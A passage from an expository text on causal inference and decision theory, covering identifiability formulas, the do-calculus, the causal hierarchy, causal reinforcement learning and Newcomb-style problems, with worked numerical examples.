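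Blom, Bongers and Mooij had earlier used the same law to argue for causal constraints models. These keep the law as a single constraint, with a list of the interventions under which it holds. If interventions set all four quantities to values that violate the law, the model has no solution. An ordinary structural model that calculates pressure from the other three would allow those values, because setting the pressure deletes the equation that contains the law.

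Another response is that cycles appear because the model leaves out time. Today's price affects tomorrow's supply, which affects the next day's price, and a graph with separate nodes for each day has no cycle. Kalinin takes this view of many physical systems, but points out that the equation for the equilibrium does not show which variable drove the others.

In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) study systems in which several agents respond to one another, such as companies in an electricity market. An intervention can change an agent's action, its payoff, the set of agents or the rule for choosing among equilibria. One then solves for the new equilibrium. The result is well defined if the changed system has exactly one solution, but some systems have several. If two firms each match the other's price, any common price is an equilibrium, and the equations alone don't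 determine which one occurs. Dadgostari and Nazemi also show that ordinary d-separation can imply false independences in cyclic systems, and that converting the graph to an acyclic one can lose effects that pass through feedback.

### Conditioning on who sets the variable

One can also represent an action without surgery by adding a node F that indicates who sets the variable, leaving all the arrows in place and conditioning on F. Pearl used such a switch to derive the truncated factorisation. Heckerman and Shachter start from decisions of this kind, and the statistician Philip Dawid, who also favours this approach, calls F a regime indicator.

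If the hospital orders treatment for everyone, conditioning on F gives the same recovery rate as surgery:

P(Y = 1 | F = set to 1) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.70

The calculation relies on two conditions:

- P(z | F) = P(z), so the order doesn't change the share of severe cases.
- P(y | x, z, F) = P(y | x, z), so patients with the same severity and treatment have the same chance of recovery whoever chose the treatment.

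Surgery relies on the same conditions, but F makes them explicit. The hospital could check them by comparing periods with and without the order. If dropping the ward round harms patients, the second condition is false, and the graph needs an arrow from F to recovery. Similarly, a graph of a gift of stolen money needs arrows from the gift to both wealth and happiness. The first condition fails if the hospital issues its order only in wards for severe cases. Conditioning on F = set to 1 would then give a recovery rate of 0.50, which isn't the effect of treating everyone.

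The two accounts give the same numbers but start from different basic ideas. Pearl starts with mechanisms and interventions. Heckerman and Shachter start with choices, outcomes and possible states of the world. They define a decision as a cause of an outcome if a different choice could have changed the outcome. Whether one uncontrolled variable causes another then depends on which decisions are available. In their example, a person's gender may be a cause of breast cancer with respect to genetic surgery at conception, but not with respect to a sex-change operation at birth. For Pearl, an arrow represents a mechanism regardless of which decisions are available.

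Pearl objects that influence diagrams require someone to foresee every act, and that objection applies here too. Adding F also doesn't settle whether an agent's own choice can count as setting F.

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard definition of what caused a particular event can be restated without interventions, in terms of what would be true in the most similar possible situations.

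### Which actions count as interventions

A researcher can't tell whether a gift of stolen money is an atomic intervention on wealth without already knowing whether the gift affects happiness directly. Heckerman and Shachter raised this as a problem with treating interventions as basic. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this circularity can make a causal model impossible to test.

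An invented conversation illustrates the problem. Omar has data on two quantities, A and B, and Sofia tells him that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its old distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too, so Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A keeps its old distribution, and Sofia says that her prediction was right. But because she dismissed the result that contradicted her model, the result that agreed with it is not evidence for the model. She could have defended her model the same way even if B caused A.

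Sofia counts an action as an intervention only if it produces the result her model predicts for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the observational data also passes every experimental test. Even the reversed barometer graph, in which the barometer causes changes in the air pressure, would pass. If someone pushes the needle down and the pressure stays the same, a defender of the graph can say that the push must also have interfered with the pressure.

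They then list four requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- An action counts as an intervention in the model if it produces the same distribution.
- No action counts as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the graph rules out.

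Each of these seems reasonable, but for actions that change the distribution, only Sofia's rule satisfies all four. A testable model must therefore violate at least one.

One option is to count only interventions that cut a variable off from all its causes. Another is to treat every action as an intervention on a single variable. Under either rule, an experiment can refute the cholesterol model. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version, a heart-disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL, while in observational data it rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. Raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit but the score by 2, not the 0.5 the model predicts. Sofia could defend the model by denying that this was an intervention on total cholesterol. The stricter rules can also reject sensible models when people can change several variables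 at once.

A compromise is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable. A study of smoking would then exclude participants who also took up exercise to protect their hearts. But people can disagree about which action is simplest. In another of the paper's examples, a person can go to any of three positions on the left, two of which give a reward of +1 and one a reward of −1. The model predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the prediction is wrong, because the nearest position always gives −1.

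Jørgensen and colleagues accept that established sciences often settle such questions through experimental protocols and shared conventions, but they doubt that such conventions exist for AI systems. For example, developers might train a language model to be more honest using human feedback or a written set of principles, and there is no agreement on whether these count as the same intervention on honesty. The problem also arises when a language model proposes experiments, a human scientist carries them out, and the model evaluates the results.

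The hospital can make its prediction testable by deciding beforehand that any order from the director to treat every patient counts as do(X = 1). If only 60% of patients then recover, its managers can't dismiss the result by saying the order wasn't a real intervention.

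## When the effect of an action can be computed from observation

Suppose an AI agent is about to take over choosing treatments at a clinic. It has logs of the doctors' decisions and their results, but it hasn't treated anyone yet. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a clinic like this to show how logs can mislead. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually by trial and error.

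With one choice of numbers for their example, the doctors give treatment A to the oldest 200 of 1,000 patients and treatment B to the other 800. A would cure the youngest 40% of all patients, and B only the youngest 10%. None of the 200 patients given A recover, because they are too old for either treatment to work, while 100 of the 800 given B recover. Privacy rules keep ages out of the logs, so the agent finds a recovery rate of 0% for A and 12.5% for B. But if it gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover with A and 10% with B.

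More logs of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent needs P(recovery | do(A)) and the logs contain only P(recovery | A). An effect is identifiable if one can compute it from observational probabilities together with the causal graph. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) defines this more formally: the effect is identifiable if P(y | do(x)) is the same in every two models that have the same graph and the same observational probabilities, with every combination of observed values possible. If P(y | do(x)) differs between two such models, no calculation from the graph and the data can be right for both.

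When the data cover every variable in the graph and no hidden cause affects two of them, every effect is identifiable, because the truncated factorisation gives the answer. The difficulty comes from hidden common causes, such as age in the clinic's logs.

### The back-door formula

The hospital in the earlier example recorded how severe each case was, so an analyst can work out the effect of its treatment in three steps:

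1. Split the patients by severity. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(y | do(x)) is the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)).
2. Replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z), because treatment doesn't affect how severe a case was beforehand.
3. Replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), because no back-door path stays open among patients with the same severity.

The result is the back-door formula:

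P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Every term on the right is a frequency in the hospital's records. Half the patients were severe cases. Among treated patients, 90 of the 100 mild cases and 200 of the 400 severe cases recovered, so the recovery rate if everyone got the treatment is 0.5 · 90/100 + 0.5 · 200/400 = 0.70. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.55. Graph surgery gave the same figures, but this calculation didn't require anyone to intervene or know the mechanisms in advance.

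In general, the formula holds for any set of variables Z that meets the back-door criterion, which requires that no variable in Z is a descendant of X and that Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that scientists used the formula long before anyone stated the criterion. The criterion added a way to judge from a graph whether a particular adjustment is valid.

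Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the analyst also compared only patients who felt equally well a day after treatment, this would hide part of the treatment's benefit. Even adjusting for a variable from before the treatment can bias the estimate. This happens when the variable is a collider between two hidden causes, one affecting the treatment and the other affecting the outcome, because adjusting for it opens a non-causal path between treatment and outcome.

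The data must also contain the right comparisons. If the clinic's logs included age, age would meet the back-door criterion, but the agent still couldn't use the formula. No young patient ever received A, so the logs have no recovery rate for young patients given A. This is why the definition of identifiability requires every combination of values to be possible.

### The front-door formula

Sometimes an effect is identifiable even though the confounder is hidden. Pearl gives the example of smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y). The tobacco industry had suggested that a hidden genotype (U) both causes cancer and makes people crave nicotine. The graph is:

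```
X → Z → Y
X ← U → Y
```

Nobody can adjust for U, but tar makes it possible to compute the effect in two steps.

The effect of smoking (X) on tar (Z) needs no adjustment. The only back-door path is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider at Y blocks it, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).

An open back-door path, Z ← X ← U → Y, connects tar to cancer through smoking. Adjusting for smoking blocks this path, so the back-door formula gives P(y | do(z)) as the sum of P(y | x′, z) · P(x′) over the two values of x′, smoker and non-smoker.

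Since smoking affects cancer only through tar, one can chain the two effects together:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)

For illustration, suppose that half the population smokes and that a survey finds these invented figures.

| | Share with tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate with tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Smokers | 80% | 15% | 25% |

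23% of smokers and 7% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 16 percentage points. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the cancer rate is 0.20 with tar and 0.10 without it. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.8 · 0.20 + 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.18, and if nobody did, it would be 0.2 · 0.20 + 0.8 · 0.10 = 0.12. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 6 points, and the genotype accounts for the other 10.

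The front-door formula shows that measuring a variable the action affects can give an analyst what they need to compute the action's effect. Pearl remarks that most statisticians had considered such measurements useless or even harmful. But the formula depends on strong assumptions, and the figure of 6 points is wrong if smoking also causes cancer in some way that doesn't involve tar, or if the genotype affects tar directly.

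### The do-calculus

Both formulas follow from three rules that Pearl called a calculus of actions, now known as the do-calculus. Each rule allows one change to an expression if a d-separation holds in an altered graph. X, Y, Z and W can be single variables or sets of variables.

- Rule 1 adds or removes an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X.
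- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3 adds or removes an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and then the arrows into every variable in Z that isn't an ancestor of W.

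Rule 1 is the ordinary test for irrelevant information, applied to the graph after surgery. For example, someone who knows the air pressure can ignore the barometer when predicting a storm. Rule 2 covers cases where setting a variable and observing it are equivalent, such as treatment among patients of equal severity. Rule 3 covers actions that don't affect the outcome, such as pushing the barometer's needle to prevent a storm.

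Without its exception for ancestors, Rule 3 would sometimes equate probabilities that differ. Suppose the hospital's treatment makes patients drowsy. In the ordinary records, a drowsy patient has probably been treated, and is therefore probably a severe case. If the hospital treats everyone, drowsiness is no longer evidence of severity. So P(severe | do(treated), drowsy) differs from P(severe | drowsy), even though treatment has no effect on severity.

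Huang and Valtorta show that Rule 1 is redundant. Whenever it applies, one can use Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 to delete the action.

The rules also solve problems that neither formula covers. In a graph that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues discuss, W affects Z, Z affects X, and X affects Y. One hidden cause affects both W and X, and another affects both W and Y:

```
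W → Z → X → Y
W ← U1 → X
W ← U2 → Y
```

Without adjustment, the path X ← Z ← W ← U2 → Y is open. Adjusting for W or Z blocks that path but opens X ← U1 → W ← U2 → Y, because W is a collider there and Z is its descendant. The front-door formula doesn't apply either, because there is no variable between X and Y. Pearl recalled that he found no solution until Bareinboim suggested trying the do-calculus. Since Z affects Y only through X, Rule 3 lets us add do(z). Once Z is set, X and Y have no open back-door path, so Rule 2 replaces do(x) with x. The result is P(x, y | do(z)) divided by P(x | do(z)), and adjusting for W gives both.

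In 1994, Pearl called the rules "possibly complete", meaning they might be enough to derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved in 2006 that they are. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl extended the proof to effects among people with a given observed characteristic, P(y | do(x), z). An agent needs these conditional effects to evaluate a policy that responds to observations, but they may not be identifiable even when P(y | do(x)) is.

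Huang and Valtorta also give an algorithm, so nobody has to search for the right sequence of rules by hand. It discards variables that are irrelevant to the outcome under the action, then groups the rest by the hidden causes they share. For each group, it tries to compute a factor from the observational distribution by adding and dividing probabilities. If it succeeds for every group, it multiplies the factors into a formula for the effect. If it fails for any group, the effect isn't identifiable, which means no method could derive it from the same graph and data.

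These mathematical proofs establish what follows from a graph, but they provide no evidence that the graph is right. If the hospital's records omitted another confounder, the back-door formula would still return 0.70 and 0.55, with no sign of an error. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee list three places an agent's graph can come from: a standard template, prior knowledge or an algorithm that infers structure from data. Each involves its own assumptions. At the hospital, the best evidence for the graph would probably come from asking the doctors how they decide.

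### Two models with the same data

Suppose that an agent watches a worker who turns on a switch on half of all mornings. A gate opens on 80% of the mornings when the switch is on and 20% of those when it is off. The agent considers two explanations:

- In the confounder model, a hidden timetable U is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The worker follows it, so X = U, and the gate Y separately matches U 80% of the time. The switch isn't connected to the gate.
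- In the direct-cause model, the worker turns on the switch at random, and the gate matches the switch 80% of the time.

| | Confounder model | Direct-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, gate open | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Switch on, gate closed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch off, gate open | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch off, gate closed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(gate open \| do(switch on)) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| P(gate open \| do(switch off)) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

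The agent can't learn whether the switch works just by watching, however long it watches. A graph that allows both explanations, with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of the two, doesn't help either. Pearl showed that this pattern generally makes an effect impossible to compute from observation.

Each model leaves part of this graph unused. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues construct two others in which the direct influence and the hidden cause both operate. These two models have the same observational distribution, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

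An action can have an effect even when it is completely uncorrelated with the outcome. In another of their examples, half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover. The treatment might be useless. Or it might be able to cure a quarter of all patients, none of whom the doctors happened to treat, in which case treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 3/4.

### The causal hierarchy

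Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about a system into three levels. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) describe each level as requiring more detailed information than the one below. The last column of the table follows a short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

| Level | Question about the gate | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often is the gate open when the switch is on? | observational data |
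| Intervention | How often would it be open if the agent turned the switch on every day? | a randomised trial, or a causal graph with data |
| Counterfactual | The switch was off today and the gate stayed closed. Would it have opened if the switch had been on? | structural equations, or facts about them |

Trials can't settle every counterfactual question. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover and the rest die, and the same happens among the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without treatment in the second.

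Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the lower levels almost never determine the higher ones, meaning that a structural causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. The level of association never determines the level of intervention. Whenever the variables in a model depend on one another, one can build a second model in which a single hidden cause sets all of them. The second model fits the observations equally well, but intervening on one of its variables doesn't affect the others. If the variables are independent, one can instead add an influence that doesn't show in the data, as in the example of the untreated quarter.

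Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result with a different measure of size. They find that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a mathematical term for a negligibly small set.

The theorem still allows causal inference, since the back-door and front-door formulas compute the effects of interventions by combining observational data with a causal graph. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) add in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* that causal assumptions without the observational distribution also leave these effects undetermined. Someone who knew the hospital's graph but had no records couldn't calculate the 0.70. An ordinary Bayesian network never identifies an effect, because its arrows represent only which variables are independent given which others.

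### What an agent can do when an effect is not identifiable

The most direct solution is to experiment. If the agent itself turned on the switch, without access to the timetable, the gate would open on about half of those mornings under the confounder model and on 80% under the direct-cause model. A few dozen mornings would usually be enough to tell which model is correct.

When an experiment on X is too expensive or dangerous, other experiments may answer the same question. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, its effect on cancer can be computed from a trial of smoking's effect on tar and a trial of tar's effect on cancer. Pearl shows that this works even if smoking and tar also have a hidden common cause. The result of two actions together can also be easier to predict than the result of one. In one of Pearl's graphs, the joint effect of setting X and a second variable is identifiable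 even though the effect of setting X alone isn't.

An agent that can't experiment may still be able to bound the effect. Turning the switch on would have changed nothing on the 40% of mornings when it was already on and the gate opened. On the 50% of mornings when the switch was off, turning it on might have opened the gate every time or never. P(gate open | do(switch on)) is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, P(gate open | do(switch off)) is between 0.1 and 0.6. Because these ranges overlap, the agent can't tell whether the switch helps.

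The agent can narrow this range by making further assumptions, though the data can't confirm them. If turning on the switch never stops the gate from opening, then the 10% of mornings when the gate opened with the switch off also count toward the lower bound, which rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If there is no hidden common cause, the answer is exactly 0.8.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee relate these options to how reinforcement learning agents learn. In online learning, the agent tries out actions itself. In off-policy learning, it learns from data that another policy produced, and the standard methods assume no hidden confounding. This assumption fails in one of their examples, where hidden stocking errors in a shop affect both the manager's orders and the profit. In the logs, not ordering when stock is low brings an average profit of 0.1, but an agent that made the same choice itself would average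 0.82. Imitating the people in the logs can fail for similar reasons.

In causal offline-to-online learning, the agent first learns what it can from the logs and then refines its policy by experiment. The approach includes methods for using confounded logs without treating the correlations in them as causal effects.

Bounds computed from such logs can still reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. In the clinic, 100 of the 1,000 patients recovered with B. Between none and all of the 200 patients who got A would have recovered with B, so B's recovery rate if everyone got it is between 10% and 30%. For A, the logs only narrow the rate to between 0% and 80%. If new patients resemble the old ones, the agent should therefore test A first. Once enough trials show that about 40% of patients recover with A, it can choose A without testing B, because B's rate is at most 30%.

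## Whether an agent's own choice counts as an intervention

An AI agent that evaluates treatments at the clinic with P(recovery | do(A)) ignores the causes of its own choice, such as its code and training data. This is usually harmless, because the code affects patients only through the treatments the agent picks. Cases are difficult when something else in the agent's surroundings depends on the same causes as its choice.

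### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already examined the person and forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two, and nobody can change the contents now.

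One way to compare the options is to condition on each of them:

- One box: 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000

The other way is to treat the choice as an intervention. The probability that the opaque box is full, q, is then the same for both options:

- do(one box): q · $1,000,000
- do(both boxes): q · $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever q is.

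Under evidential decision theory, an agent should condition on its action and pick the one it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, it should pick the action with the best effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the two differ only in how they weight each hidden state s of the world. When evaluating an action a, an evidential agent uses P(s | a) and a causal agent uses P(s). In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box.

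The conflict also arises when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If her accuracy is R, conditioning favours one box whenever R · $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 + (1 − R) · $1,000,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) points out that this is true for any R above 0.5005. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

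### Three places to operate on the graph

The choice and the prediction go together although neither causes the other, so a causal graph has to show what connects them. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, do this with a mechanised causal graph, which has an extra node for each variable's mechanism. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's policy. The predictor studies the person before she forecasts, so the way she predicts depends on that policy:

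```
policy → choice → money
policy → prediction rule → prediction → money
```

(The drawing leaves out the mechanism of the money, which makes no difference here. Researchers also use such graphs to detect which parts of a system are agents.)

Each decision theory corresponds to an operation on this graph:

- An evidential agent conditions on the choice. The back-door path from the choice through the policy to the prediction is open, so taking one box is evidence that the box is full.
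- A causal agent intervenes on the choice. Surgery deletes the arrow from the policy to the choice, and the choice no longer carries information about the prediction.
- A functional agent intervenes on the policy. Both routes to the money start there, so changing the policy changes the prediction as well as the choice, and the agent takes one box.

Functional decision theory is the newest of the three. Its supporters think of a decision as the output of a rule that may operate in several places at once, such as a person's head and a predictor's model of that person.

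Evidential and causal agents also need different data. An evidential agent can watch similar people play and record what they win, but a causal agent needs a randomised trial whose assignments the predictor can't foresee. In that trial, the group assigned both boxes would earn $1,000 more on average. If the predictor could foresee the assignments, the group assigned one box would win almost all the $1 million prizes. "Setting the choice" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as setting someone's total cholesterol, unless we specify whether the predictor can foresee it.

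### The case for treating a choice as an intervention

Causal decision theorists have their own case, in which conditioning seems to lead to a bad choice. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

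If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, conditioning gives $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. But a person with the lesion who turns down a cigarette still has it. Surgery deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so the risk of cancer is the same whether or not the person smokes, and smoking is better by $1,000. Because everyone knows that real smoking causes cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an evidential agent therefore refuses to pet a kitten.

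Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of this debate is misplaced because the two sides condition on different events. One side conditions on the person smoking, and the other on an action that causes the person to smoke. Only the first event is evidence of the lesion. On this view, both sides can use the same formula for expected utility, and they disagree about what kind of event a choice is. Pearl endorsed the suggestion, as did the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in a 2016 paper.

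There is a practical reason to hold the causes of a choice fixed. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the example of an American football coach who watches a recording of a game he lost after calling a pass play. If he wants to call better plays in future, he should ask how a running play would have turned out in the situation he actually faced, rather than what would have had to happen earlier in the game to make him call one.

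### An agent whose choice has no outside cause

In the technical sense, an intervention on a variable is a cause from outside the model that is independent of the variable's usual causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that an agent may have to choose when no such cause exists. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a person's character and circumstances completely determine which boxes they take, and that the predictor errs only because she can't observe all of these causes. Then nothing could count as an intervention, but the person still has to decide. The same would be true of a robot, and almost nobody thinks a robot's will is free from causation.

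Even if there is an outside cause, it may be the wrong kind. Schwarz imagines random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles that sometimes make the hand take one box. The fluctuations meet the technical definition because they are independent of the person's character. But the person doesn't control them, so there is no reason to evaluate a choice by conditioning on them.

Another problem comes from a 2017 paper by Stern and concerns agents who are unsure how the world works. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, agents like it intervene to smoke with probability 0.9 and stay healthy with probability 0.9, and the two are independent. Under the second, both probabilities are 0.1, and the two are again independent. The agent's overall probability of staying healthy is 0.5. If it conditions on an intervention to smoke, the probability of the first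 hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of staying healthy becomes

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82

Smoking has no effect on health under either hypothesis, yet it now looks very good for the agent.

Stern's remedy is to calculate the value of each action within each causal model the agent considers possible, then average the results, weighted by the agent's current confidence in each model. Smoking and not smoking then both give a probability of 0.5. One can get the same result by drawing the unknown hypothesis as another common cause of smoking and health, then deleting its arrow into smoking.

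Schwarz accepts this remedy but argues that it makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider one model in which the opaque box is full and another in which it is empty. Within each model, ordinary conditioning on the choice gives $1,000 more for taking both boxes than for taking one. Averaging the models with weights that don't depend on the choice therefore favours taking both boxes, without a do-operator or any assumption about free will. This is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s.

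Defenders of surgery have a different reply. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) credits Hitchcock with pointing out that do(A) isn't an event in the original probability space, so nobody can condition on it. It stands for a second probability distribution, obtained by editing the graph. An agent can edit its model whether or not prior causes determine what it will do, just as an engineer can calculate how a bridge would behave under a load it will never carry.

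This reply seems to answer the objection about determined agents. But if do(A) isn't an event, Glymour and Meek must be wrong that the two camps merely condition on different events. The reply also doesn't show that the arrow into the choice is the right one to delete. Deleting that arrow has to be justified by what the agent wants to find out, and functional decision theorists want to find out something else.

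### What an agent knows about itself

Evidential decision theorists can avoid the bad advice about smoking without surgery. The philosopher Ellery Eells suggested in 1982 that people with the lesion would notice a craving, or "tickle", for a cigarette. The back-door path is then

```
smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer
```

and conditioning on the craving blocks it. For illustration, suppose that half the population has the lesion. 90% of people with the lesion feel the craving, compared with 10% of the others. 80% of those who feel it smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't.

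| Group | Cancer rate among smokers | Cancer rate among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74% | 26% |
| People who feel the craving | 89% | 89% |
| People who don't | 11% | 11% |

A person who feels the craving already has evidence of a higher cancer risk, and choosing to smoke adds no more. So an evidential agent that conditions on its craving will smoke, as a causal agent would. Vassend notes that sophisticated evidential theorists in effect condition on confounders, as the back-door formula does.

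The defence also changes the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem. If people know their own policies precisely, the policy blocks the path between the choice and the prediction, and conditioning favours taking both boxes. An evidentialist who wants to take one box must therefore say that people in Newcomb's problem lack this self-knowledge. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, says something close to this. According to Neal, Ahmed requires that a person facing the boxes have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else in that position.

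Given that condition, evidentialists mainly argue that their way of choosing pays better. Ahmed and Huw Price point out that in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that each one-boxer still left $1,000 behind.

Ahmed has also criticised causal decision theory using a story in which Death has an appointment with a man tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city by perfectly predicting where the man would go. Yudkowsky and Soares add the option of buying, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. If the man lets the coin choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving, and otherwise he has none. But a causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so it calculates that it already has about an even chance of escaping and won't pay for the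 coin. This is a serious problem for the causal view, because the agent knows that it will die without the coin.

Evidential decision theory has a problem case too, and here the tickle defence doesn't help. A person hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfectly accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

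- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so an evidential agent pays, while causal and functional agents refuse. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. The letter is a collider between the termites and the prediction of her action, so receiving it makes the two dependent. Knowing her own desires doesn't remove this dependence, because the letter is about what she actually does. If one house in a hundred has termites, people who pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose an average of $990 without preventing any termites.

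Vassend argues that conditioning on confounders can also fail in much more ordinary cases. Suppose that a machine works when two of its parts are in the same state. Left alone, the second part follows the first 90% of the time. An owner who can't see the first part could force the second into either state, but the machine would then work only half the time. The owner should leave it alone, and it seems natural to give these two reasons:

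- Leaving the machine alone doesn't change the probability that it works.
- Interfering lowers this probability.

Evidential probabilities can't fit both reasons. If the owner interferes with probability 0.2, the overall probability that the machine works is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82, so leaving it alone appears to raise the probability to 0.9. An evidential agent still makes the right choice, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. An evidentialist may reasonably care only about that choice, but Vassend objects to the reasoning, which matters when an owner has no exact probabilities and can only compare the effects of acting and not acting.

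### Slot machines that respond to a player's inclination

A craving helps an evidential agent because it makes the choice itself uninformative. An inclination can also show which option is better. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino that exploits its customers' habits. Which of two slot machines a player feels like using depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The machines detect both and adjust their payouts. Half the players feel drawn to each machine, and the chances of winning are as follows.

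| Player's inclination | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

Players who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. If an inspector assigns players to machines at random, each machine pays out 0.5 · 15% + 0.5 · 45% = 30% of the time. In symbols, P(win | X = 1) is 0.15 and P(win | do(X = 1)) is 0.30, and the figures are the same for machine 2. A standard learning algorithm that tries both machines would find no difference between them and win 30% of the time. But players who notice which machine they want and then use the other one win 45% of the time.

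The 45% is the answer to a counterfactual question: how often would the players who chose machine 1 have won on machine 2? Neither the casino's records nor the inspector's trial can answer this alone, but together they can. Let p be the chance of winning on machine 2 for players drawn to machine 1. The trial's result for machine 2 is an average over both kinds of player:

0.30 = 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · p

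so p is 0.45. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl conclude that a rational agent in such a setting needs both experimental and observational data.

Surgery on the choice discards the inclination if the graph has only one node for both. The remedy is to give the inclination its own node, between the hidden conditions and the choice:

```
conditions → inclination → choice → win
conditions → win
```

The player can now observe the inclination and intervene on the choice. The quantity to maximise is P(win | do(choice), inclination), as in any other causal decision based on an observation. The example is therefore an argument against surgery on a graph that treats inclination and choice as the same thing, not against treating the choice as an intervention. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee generalise this into a rule for agents that have their own biases and face an adversary. The agent forms an initial intention,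 treats it as evidence, and only then acts.

An evidential agent would also play against its inclination if it knew the figures in the table. The casino's records alone couldn't supply them, because no player in those records acted against their inclination.

### Choosing the policy instead of the act

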